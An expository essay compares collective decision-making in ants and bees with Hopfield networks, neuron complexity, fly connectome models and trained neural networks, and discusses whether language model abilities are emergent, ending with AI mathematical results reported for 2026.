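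Deneubourg's formula describes the colony's behaviour well, but it is weaker evidence about what each ant does, because researchers chose k and n to fit the traffic on the bridge. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) studied individual ants in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*. They filmed colonies exploring an empty arena, recorded about 600,000 movements, and estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had passed over it. An ant's turn depended on the difference between the pheromone on its left and right, divided by the total. This proportional response corresponds to an exponent of 1.

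Perna and colleagues showed mathematically that the proportional rule produces a steep choice curve like Deneubourg's when the direction in which each ant walks also varies randomly. In simulations, ants that followed the rule formed trails, although the rule alone seems unable to make them settle on one branch. The steepness is therefore probably a result of how the ants move and need not be part of their response to pheromone. This is a good example of weak emergence, and it shows why inferring the units' rule from the behaviour of the whole is risky.

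### Choosing a nest

When a honeybee colony splits, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and the swarm hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a suitable cavity. A scout that finds one returns and does a waggle dance, which indicates the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the longer she tends to dance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Once enough scouts (a quorum) are at one site, they return and prepare the swarm to fly.

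This is positive feedback again, and it creates a problem if two sites are about equally good. Both groups of scouts can grow at the same time, but the swarm has only one queen and cannot move to two places.

In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Thomas Seeley and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked visiting scouts with a different colour of paint for each box. Scouts from one box often butted other scouts with their heads while giving a short beep, mainly scouts that were dancing to advertise the other box. A dancer that received enough of these stop signals stopped dancing.

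Suppose chance has produced 33 scouts for one box and 27 for the other. A dancer in the smaller group has 33 opponents that might stop it, while a dancer in the larger group has only 27. The gap therefore tends to widen until one group wins. In Seeley and colleagues' mathematical model, stop signals between the two groups broke the deadlock between equal sites.

*Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* reports that, among foraging honeybees, a single stop signal makes a dancer pause briefly and rarely ends the dance, but many signals together reduce recruitment. A neuron likewise responds to the sum of many weak inputs. It also matters which bees stop which. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compared four kinds of inhibition in a model of colonies choosing between two feeders, and found that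 the kind used can strongly affect how well a colony adapts when the feeders change.

Seeley and colleagues chose the term "cross inhibition" because neuroscientists use it for a similar process in brains. When a monkey judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, some neurons become more active as evidence for "left" builds up, and others as evidence for "right" builds up. In a standard model, each group inhibits the other, and the monkey decides when one group's activity reaches a threshold.

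James Marshall and colleagues (2009), in *On Optimal Decision-Making in Brains and Social Insect Colonies*, had already made the comparison precise. In the model of the brain, each group's activity y grows with its evidence I, leaks away at a rate ℓ, and falls in proportion to the other group's activity, with strength w. Leaving out random noise, the changes are:

$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = I_1 - \ell y_1 - w y_2, \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = I_2 - \ell y_2 - w y_1$$

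Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the lead of the first group changes:

$$\frac{d(y_1-y_2)}{dt} = (I_1 - I_2) + (w-\ell)(y_1-y_2)$$

If the leak is larger than the inhibition, the lead keeps shrinking and old evidence fades. If the inhibition is larger, an early lead grows whether or not later evidence supports it. When the two are equal, the last term disappears and the lead equals the total evidence for one option minus the total for the other. Statisticians have proved that adding up evidence this way until the lead reaches a threshold is the fastest procedure, on average, for any given error rate. A higher threshold makes the decision slower but more accurate. The model of the brain comes close to this optimal procedure when leak and inhibition are both strong and equal.

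Marshall and colleagues then wrote similar equations for insect colonies, replacing the activity of each group of neurons with the number of scouts committed to each site. They found that a honeybee swarm could also make optimal decisions, but only if scouts for one site could switch directly to the other. The stop signals that Seeley and colleagues later observed don't cause direct switching, because a bee that stops dancing is at first uncommitted. The optimality result therefore may not apply to real swarms, but they do share the general design of two competing groups, inhibition between them and a threshold.

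Adding up evidence about which option is better may be the wrong task for a swarm. If two sites are equally good, it makes no difference which one the bees pick, and comparing them at length wastes time. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* analysed a model based on stop signals and found that the deadlock between two equal options can break when both are good and persist when both are poor. Staying deadlocked between poor options makes sense, because the swarm may do better to keep looking.

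Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also choose nests by sending out scouts and waiting for a quorum. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) shows with mathematical models that each scout need only accept a site that exceeds her own threshold and then recruit nestmates, or reject it and keep searching. Biologists once thought that some scouts compared sites directly, but the models show that this is unnecessary.

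The colony can compare sites if its members have different thresholds. Suppose 100 ants have thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 100. A site of quality 60 satisfies 60 of them and a site of quality 70 satisfies 70, so the better site gets more support. If every ant had a threshold of 50, all of them would accept both sites and the colony could not tell which was better. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, choose in this way, and suggested that neurons, which can only fire or stay silent, might do so too.

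Colonies can even avoid mistakes that their members make. In *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals*, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt (2011) gave *Temnothorax* ants a choice between two nests, each better than the other in one respect. They then added a decoy, a third nest clearly worse than one of the two. The decoy should not affect the choice between the original nests, but it changed the preferences of ants that chose alone. Whole colonies kept the same preference with or without it. Sasaki and Pratt's explanation was that a lone ant visits all the nests and compares them, whereas most ants in a colony see only one and so cannot compare.

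This is one of the clearest cases of a collective doing better than its units, but the experiment tests single ants in an unnatural situation. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes that workers rarely decide in isolation from their colony, and that evolution has not adapted them for living alone. Also, in earlier work recounted in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies beat individuals at a difficult perceptual task but did worse than individuals at an easy one.

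Positive feedback can also cause inconsistencies. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, calculated how often a group picks the best of several options when its members follow one another. The feedback strength that makes the best choice most likely depends on the number of options. If a group keeps the same strength when somebody adds an option, its preferences can shift in ways that might look irrational. So the immunity that Sasaki and Pratt found depends on how the colony makes its decision.

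### Fixed networks and moving units

All these systems use positive feedback to turn a small difference into a clear outcome. In a Hopfield network, units that belong to the same pattern support one another, and ants and bees recruit others that then recruit more. Feedback alone would amplify errors just as readily, so something must also suppress the alternatives. Negative weights do this in the network, and stop signals do it in the swarm. On the bridge, the only restraints are that an ant on one branch cannot mark the other and that old pheromone evaporates. This weak restraint may be why trails lock in so easily. The systems also use a threshold to turn varying levels of support into a decision. The threshold is sharp in Hopfield's units and in a quorum, and gradual in the ants' response to a trail.

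Brains and colonies settle on one of several states in similar ways, but they store what they know very differently. A Hopfield network of 100 units has 4,950 weights, one for each pair, and stores its patterns only in those weights. This works because the same two units remain connected. Two ants may meet once and never again, so they have no lasting connection for experience to change. The trail on a bridge instead stores one quantity for each branch, which any ant can detect. That is enough to record which branch is busier, but not to hold a hundred different patterns.

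Werfel (2026), in *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence*, describes how collectives of moving units learn despite this. The units can change individually, form temporary structures, or alter their surroundings, as ants do with pheromone. Deborah Gordon's essay on the memory of ant colonies, which the World Economic Forum republished, gives examples. Red wood ants use the same trails to the same trees year after year, although they spend the winter huddled in the nest. In spring, an older ant walks its usual trail with a younger one, which keeps to that trail after the older ant dies. Gordon also disturbed harvester ant colonies for several days, for instance by putting down toothpicks that workers had to clear away. After she stopped, the colonies still behaved as if disturbed. Ants had switched tasks and moved to other parts of the nest, and the old pattern of encounters took time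 to return.

Mobility also has advantages. A moving unit can gather information in many places, whereas a fixed network needs a unit in each. Werfel argues that for some tasks a mobile collective can match a fixed one with far fewer units, and that moving units can perform more complex computations if they stay still for a while or move predictably. Ants may also make up for their poor connections by being individually more capable than neurons. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) questions the habit of modelling ants, fish and birds as simple switches, since these animals have considerable abilities of their own. If so, some of the colony's apparent intelligence may belong to the individual ants, and colonies are a less pure example of what simple units can do together than Hopfield networks are.

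Each of these mechanisms solves only a narrow class of problems. Hopfield could not get his network to recall more than four patterns in sequence. A trail can select a path and a swarm can select a site, but neither can do both, and natural selection on whole colonies had a very long time to adjust the rules behind each. Argentine ants have solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, but only after experimenters translated it into a maze in which every route was a legal series of moves. The colony then found a short path to food, as it does on a bridge.

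## Are neurons simple, and does the brain run without central control?

Hopfield defined his units to be simple, but a real neuron may do far more than add up its inputs. People who cite brains as proof of what simple parts can do usually assume that neurons are simple, and often that no part of the brain is in charge. Neuroscientists can now test the first assumption by trying to copy a single neuron, and the second by tracing almost every neuron in a fly.

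### How complicated one neuron is

A neuron receives signals at synapses, its points of contact with other cells. Most of these are on its dendrites, the branches that extend from the cell body. In the textbook picture, the signals travel down the dendrites and add up, and the cell fires if the total reaches a threshold. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024) warn in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* that this picture leaves out much of what happens along the way.

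One important omission is a protein called the NMDA receptor, which lets current into the cell only when the sending neuron has released the chemical glutamate and the voltage in that part of the dendrite is already high. Synapses that are close together can therefore strengthen one another's effects. Suppose that two signals each raise the voltage at the cell body by one unit when they arrive alone. Together they raise it by about two units if they arrive on different branches, but if they arrive side by side on one branch, they may open enough NMDA receptors to raise it by five. Some branches also respond more strongly when neighbouring synapses become active in sequence from the tip towards the cell body than in the reverse order.

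Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by the size of the artificial network needed to copy it well. They simulated a neuron, fed it random inputs, and recorded its voltage and when it fired. They then trained an artificial network to predict the neuron's output to the millisecond from the same inputs.

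The first test used a basic model neuron that adds up its inputs, slowly loses voltage, and fires at a threshold. An artificial network copied it almost perfectly using one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with a single unit. Nobody had told the network which of the 100 inputs were excitatory and which were inhibitory, but it learned to give them weights of opposite sign and to count recent signals more heavily than old ones.

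They mainly tried to copy a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, the outer part of the brain. The simulation reproduced the shape of the cell's dendrites and the many kinds of channel in its membrane. A good copy took a network with seven layers of 128 units each, and the published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. A single unit still failed, so the receptors account for most of the complexity but not all of it.

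Human neurons seem harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models based on tissue that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. In one comparison, a human neuron could produce about 25 NMDA spikes (voltage surges in separate parts of the dendrites) at once, while a rat neuron could produce 14.

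The review also describes a human dendrite that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation called XOR. A single threshold unit cannot do this. For the unit to fire for either input alone, each input's weight must be at least equal to the threshold. Both inputs together then total at least twice the threshold, so the unit fires for them too. The dendrite can perform XOR because its calcium spikes are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrink when the input is stronger.

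In 2026, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues published an index of how hard a neuron is to copy. It uses a network with three layers of 128 units and a score called the AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a higher chance of firing to a millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't. The formula in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the paper, simplifies to:

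$$\text{FCI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)$$

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. Twelve models of rat neurons scored between 0.19 and 0.25, and twelve models of human neurons between 0.31 and 0.43. The group's earlier paper, *what makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the NMDA receptors. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the index is logarithmic. In terms of the AUC, the network ranked about 0.3% of pairs wrongly for rat neurons and about 0.6% for human ones. Even such small shares can mean many false alarms, because the neurons fired in only about one millisecond in a thousand.

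All these results come from copying simulations, and any mistake in a simulation carries over to the copy. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network they did not find might do as well. They point out that a real neuron can learn only at its synapses, while the deeper layers of the copy stand for fixed properties of the cell. So experience cannot train a pyramidal cell from end to end, the way a deep network can be trained.

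A response can also be hard to copy without being useful. A program that scrambles its input can be extremely hard to imitate and still recognise nothing. When Hebrew University (2026) announced the latest results, it suggested that they might inspire AI built from more powerful units, but an experiment published a few months earlier suggests that such units might not learn better.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, replaced the ordinary units of an image-recognition network with units with several branches. Each branch added up its own inputs and applied its own nonlinear function, and the unit then summed the branches' outputs. The researchers kept the number of weights the same to make the comparison fair. For example, a layer of eight ordinary units with eight inputs each has 64 weights, and so does a layer of four units that each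 have four branches, with four inputs per branch.

The two kinds of network learned about equally well, as long as the branched one had at least a quarter as many units as the other. This remained true after the researchers removed 85% of the weights. Earlier studies had credited dendrites with a higher capacity for learning, but Wu and colleagues attribute that advantage mostly to the sparse connections in those models.

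The experiment did show one benefit of using fewer units, which is that they have fewer outputs to send. In computer chips, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, and long-distance signals take a lot of energy in brains too. Saving energy is therefore a plausible reason for neurons to be complicated, even if complicated neurons are no better at learning. Real dendrites may still do more than the branches in the experiment, which are much simpler and have nothing like the timing effects of NMDA receptors.

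A pyramidal cell cannot do alone what a brain does, but it probably fails the other test for a simple unit, which requires a short description of how it responds to its inputs. This hardly affects the existence proof, which only requires parts that are not intelligent. We can also treat each branch as a simpler unit, since Beniaguev and colleagues copied one branch with nine synapses using just four hidden units. The cell's complexity does count against the idea that a brain's abilities come entirely from the connections between its cells.

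### A fly's brain as a network of threshold units

There is also good evidence that very simple units are enough for some purposes. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the brain of a fruit fly with 127,400 neurons, all of which follow the same rule:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g-(v-V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

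Here v is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the effect of recent input, which fades within milliseconds. T and τ set the speed of these two processes. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With the model's settings, a resting neuron fires if roughly 160 excitatory synapses are activated at once.

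The number of synapses between each pair of neurons came from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Each neuron was treated as excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical it releases, which software had predicted from images. The 0.275 millivolts was the only number the researchers were free to choose, and nobody trained the model on any task.

When the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one run out of 100 after they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random. The behaviour therefore depended on the particular arrangement of those strengths.

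Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies, in which they could switch chosen neurons on or off with light. Of 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it includes a survey of 106 types of neuron, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but someone who answered "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. Without the survey, the accuracy was 84%.

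Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted instead that these neurons would inhibit the feeding response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, and tests in live flies confirmed this.

Another test concerned the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed it. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that hold the cell back, so a prediction based only on the direct connections would have been wrong.

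These successes don't contradict the finding that it takes a deep network to copy a pyramidal cell. The fly model predicts which neurons matter for a reflex and roughly how they affect it, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict every pulse to the millisecond. A threshold unit is therefore a good approximation of a neuron for the first purpose but a poor one for the second. The two groups also studied very different cells, and feeding and grooming are simple behaviours with well-defined inputs and outputs.

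The model's mistakes suggest where its neurons are too simple. They are silent until something excites them, so the model cannot represent a neuron that works by silencing a normally active inhibitory neuron. It also failed for a cell type that probably communicates through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse.

*Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) lists what else a wiring diagram leaves out: direct electrical links between cells, changes caused by learning, and the animal's internal state. The number of synapses between two neurons is also only a rough guide to the strength of their connection. The same circuit can do different things when different chemicals are present. Another model, of the fly's visual system, took its wiring from a connectome, but researchers still had to tune the properties of its neurons and synapses to make it work. Kyllmann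 and Keesey conclude that connectomes have been "necessary but rarely sufficient" for explaining how circuits work. The interaction structure of a brain includes more than its wiring, because some signals reach many cells at once and change how they respond.

### Who is in charge of a fly?

On the traditional view of behaviour, the senses send signals to a central system in the brain, which chooses an action and sends commands to the muscles. On the alternative view, many smaller systems each link some senses to some muscles and influence one another only loosely. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents the first map that researchers could use to seriously test both views in an animal with fairly complex behaviour. It covers the brain and nerve cord of one adult female fruit fly; the nerve cord corresponds to our spinal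 cord. Earlier maps covered the brain and nerve cord separately, so researchers could follow few of the neurons that run between them. Software traced the roughly 160,000 neurons, and 155 people spent about three and a half years correcting its mistakes.

To find out what controls what, the researchers calculated how strongly each neuron could influence every other one. They modeled a steady signal spreading from one neuron, with each neuron's activity equal to the weighted sum of its inputs. A connection's weight was its share of all the synapses onto the receiving neuron. This produced about 24 billion scores.

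The neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the throat have the most influence on the neurons that move the throat. These movements change what the sensors detect, so the sensors and neurons form a feedback loop. Longer loops connect different body parts, and one of them might stop the fly from swallowing when its crop, where it stores food, is filling too fast.

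Long-range neurons between the brain and the nerve cord coordinate these loops. Bates and colleagues sorted these neurons by their connections and found groups that matched walking, feeding, grooming, escape and other behaviours. One neuron in the escape group seems able to stiffen all six legs and, through another neuron, suppress walking. A fly that senses a threat could therefore stay in place without waiting for a central system to compare its options.

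The brain sends signals down through 1,316 neurons, but only 1,031 neurons drive muscles, glands and organs. A brain that sent only a few general commands would need far fewer neurons to carry them. Many of the descending neurons have slightly different inputs and outputs from their neighbours, so each may adapt an action to a particular situation.

Two brain regions look more like supervisors. The central complex handles navigation, and most of the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells are good or bad, belongs to a second network. Both have little influence on the neurons that drive muscles and strongly influence only a few of the long-range neurons. The central complex compares the fly's heading with the direction of its goal, and the map suggests that it corrects the steering when they differ. The mushroom body seems able to suppress backing away when the fly has learned that a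 smell means safety.

A region could be in charge and still have a low influence score, because the scores fall with distance in the network. The head of a company likewise has little direct influence on the machines in its factories, because the orders pass through other people. A stronger reason to doubt that the two regions are in charge is that they influence only some behaviours, mainly walking and steering. Damage to them also has limited and specific effects, as Bates and colleagues note, but losing its only decision-maker should leave a fly much worse off.

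The fly's nervous system is therefore decentralised, but it is not leaderless in the way an ant colony is. Some groups of neurons can override others, much as the higher layers in Brooks's robots could, a comparison Bates and colleagues also make. If a coordinator is a unit that assigns work to other units or checks what they produce, the central complex is a coordinator for steering, but nothing in the map looks like a coordinator for everything. The fly is thus not evidence for running a group of AI agents without any coordinator, or for putting one agent in charge of all the others.

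This conclusion is still tentative. The scores come from anatomy alone and do not distinguish excitation from inhibition. Researchers already knew the function of only about 9% of the long-range neurons and inferred the functions of the rest from their connections. The map also describes a single fly. Human brains may rely more on central control for tasks such as planning a holiday or following an argument, even if local circuits control breathing and balance.

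### Where the wiring comes from

Shuffling the connections ruined the simulated fly's response to sugar, so something must have put the real ones in the right places. The genome is the obvious candidate, but it may be too small to specify each connection. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this problem the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019).

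A full list of a brain's wiring would have to name the target of every synapse. In a brain with N neurons, each name takes log₂ N bits, which is about 8 bits for a worm with 302 neurons and about 36 bits for a human brain. DNA has four letters, so each letter of the genome can store 2 bits.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Bits needed to list the wiring | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
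| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | up to 10,000 | up to about 80,000 | 200 million |
| Fruit fly | 160,000 | about 100 million | about 1.7 billion | about 300 million |
| Human | 86 billion | about 100 trillion | about 3.6 million billion | about 6 billion |

The worm's genome could hold a complete list of its synapses many times over. The fly is a borderline case, because many of its synapses join the same pairs of neurons and a list of pairs would be much shorter. The human list would take about 600,000 times as much space as the whole genome has. If each neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, naming each target would take 17 bits instead of 36, but the list would still be more than 250,000 times too long. The genome also has to build the rest of the body. Humans don't have many more protein-coding genes than flies, either. Kyllmann and Keesey give a range of 13,000 to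 20,000 for flies, mice and humans, although a human brain has hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as a fly's.

The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, much as a short knitting pattern can describe a large blanket. The fly's visual system suggests how this might work. It repeats similar columns of cells across the eye, which allowed researchers to sort about 10,000 neurons into a few hundred types. A rule for connecting one type to another can then apply in every column.

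Zador argued that evolution produced much of the ability that AI researchers expect to come from learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn how, so its brain must already have roughly the right connections. He also thought the genome's limited size might be useful, because rules short enough to fit in a genome are more likely to work in many situations than a list that specifies every detail.

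The calculation proves that the genome does not list every connection in a human brain, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining detail comes from growth rules, chance or experience. In flies, the rules seem to fix much of the wiring, but not all of it. The two halves of the brain are strikingly symmetrical, and most types of neuron recur from one fly to the next. But when researchers compared two maps of the fly brain, they could not reliably find about a third of the cell types from one in the other. Humans, who spend years learning to speak and read, probably owe more of their wiring to experience, but nobody has measured how much more.

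Either way, the order in a brain is an example of knowledge-in emergence. But each animal has to grow its brain from the compressed description in its genome, and it doesn't inherit most of what its parents learned. Artificial networks don't have this bottleneck, because their developers can copy every weight.

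## What do trained artificial neural networks add to the case?

The developers of an artificial neural network can list every connection in it and say exactly what each unit does with its inputs, which nobody can yet do for a human brain. The units are also so simple that nobody would call any of them intelligent. Trained networks are therefore the clearest artificial case of many simple units doing together what none of them can do alone, and large language models are the most impressive examples so far.

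### How training organises simple units

A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes biological and artificial neurons as equally simple. Artificial neurons are simple, but it is doubtful that a pyramidal cell is. Language models also contain steps that multiply signals together, and a few lines of mathematics describe those too.

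The fixed function makes it worthwhile to have several layers. No single threshold unit can compute XOR, the operation that some human dendrites perform, but three artificial units can. Suppose both inputs are 0 or 1. The first unit outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂), the second outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the third subtracts twice the second output from the first. With no active input the result is 0, with one it is 1 − 0 = 1, and with two it is 2 − 2 = 0. If the first two units passed on their totals unchanged, the result would be 2 − x₁ − x₂, which one unit could compute alone. More generally, Havlík notes that any number of layers without a nonlinear function are equivalent to a single layer.

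In this example a person chose the weights. Nobody could do that for billions of them, so developers start with random weights and adjust each one many times by a rule known as gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The fraction is the slope, or how fast the loss would change if the weight increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit multiplies its only input, 2, by a weight of 0.5 and outputs 1 when the right answer is 3. The squared error is 4 and its slope is −8, so increasing the weight slightly would reduce the error. With η = 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight by working backwards from the error at the output.

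A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, and if training raises p to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the loss is also the number of bits needed to store the token with the model's help, so a model that learns to predict text is learning to compress it.

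The training target doesn't mention grammar or arithmetic, but training favours weights that help with both because they lower the loss. Hopfield's storage rule wrote chosen patterns directly into the weights, whereas the developers of a language model don't know in advance what its weights should be. The network has the same units before and after training, but it can write a sentence only afterwards. This is knowledge-in emergence on an enormous scale, and it is direct evidence that large numbers of simple parts are not enough for intelligence. A group of AI agents may have many members but no comparable procedure for adjusting them all towards one target.

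Havlík argues that a network's abilities are emergent in the same sense as complex phenomena in physics and biology. No single unit or layer contains the ability to recognise a cat, for example, and nobody can derive that ability from the arithmetic of the units. He also cites Summers and Dinneen's 2021 finding that changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect the outcome as much as replacing all the starting weights.

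This is good evidence for weak emergence, since it suggests that the only way to find out exactly what weights a network will end up with is to train it. But networks with different starting weights often end up about equally good at a task, so their ability can be much easier to predict than their final weights.

### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

For several years, "emergence" in language models mostly meant sudden improvement. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (mostly weights) got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

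Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if ten tokens in a row are right, and the model gets each token right independently and with the same probability. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct tokens in a row |
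|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of getting the whole answer right becomes more than five times as high, so a steady improvement in accuracy per token looks like a sudden jump in the share of correct answers.

The addition scores may have a similar explanation. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got about 32%, 53% and 95% of the individual digits right. The first increase in per-digit accuracy came from roughly doubling the model's size and the second, larger one from a thirteenfold increase, so accuracy rose more slowly per doubling the second time.

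Someone who needs correct sums will still notice a jump, because an answer with one wrong digit is useless. The new ability is real, but the scoring objection means that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the network.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation works for some of the abilities on Wei's list, but other researchers questioned whether it works for all of them. In 2024, Sheng Lu and colleagues offered a different explanation, that larger models make better use of examples in the prompt and respond better to training in following instructions. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci surveyed about 100 papers in 2025 and found that most still used "emergence" to mean the sudden appearance of an ability.

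Krakauer and colleagues think this misuses the word, whichever side is right about the curves. A program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, but nobody would call it emergent when it starts to work. They also doubt the comparison with water freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interacting weights and a huge, varied body of text.

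### Five conditions and a board game

Krakauer and colleagues look inside the system, and say that emergence typically involves at least some of these five conditions:

1. Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simple description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as at a phase transition, and the new organisation allows a new description.
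3. Compression: the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a set of basic elements, like an alphabet, with which it can encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that come from one task help the system with different tasks.

An unusual error curve is not enough to meet any of them. As some networks grow, their errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again. This looks like a phase transition, but simple statistical regression can produce the same curve. Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by work from Guth and Ménard, still in preparation in 2025, which found an internal change, in the statistical structure of a network's weights, at the peak of the errors.

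OthelloGPT is a useful test of the conditions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and turn over the opposing discs that they trap. Nobody showed the network the board or told it the rules, but it formed an internal representation of the board. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the position and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. A network that tracks the position can therefore ignore most of the game's history, as a good coarse-graining allows.

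OthelloGPT is not evidence for scaling or criticality, because the researchers' claim involved neither larger networks nor a sudden change. It is a good candidate for compression, and it might meet the novel-bases condition if the states of individual squares serve as an alphabet for describing positions. Its success in unfamiliar Othello games would not count as generalisation under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, which requires tasks or situations that differ in kind from those in training.

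Another study replied that the network's model of the board was a large "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might cover what happens to two particular squares after a move in a particular corner. Hundreds of such rules could give the right position most of the time, without any general rule for turning over discs. Krakauer and colleagues add that there was only weak evidence that the representation caused the network's correct predictions, so they don't treat OthelloGPT as an established case of emergence.

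The lack of causal evidence seems the more serious problem, because an internal board that had no effect on the predicted moves would not help to explain them. The heuristics concern how the network computes the position, and a messy calculation can still produce a simple variable that the rest of the network uses.

### Capability and intelligence

Even a clear success with OthelloGPT would show only an emergent capability, which means that a system performs a task using its own coarse-grained variables. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for a system that uses such variables to solve a broad range of problems, adapting ideas from one problem to another quickly and with few resources.

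Their example is the inverse square law, by which gravity falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. With small changes, the same idea works for electric charge, light and sound.

Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned to pair arbitrary symbols, with different pairs in each of two contexts. Both could learn this by trial and error, and as they did, their neurons came to represent the current context. A human given a verbal explanation could develop the same neural pattern within minutes. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated anything like this in a language model. They also cited research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in fairly simple situations. They concluded that language models showed emergent capability at best.

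### The theorems of 2026

AI systems then solved three famous mathematical problems in three months. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of its Navier–Stokes solution to 8 September 2026. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December, Anthropic published Claude's counterexample, which settled the invariant subspace problem.

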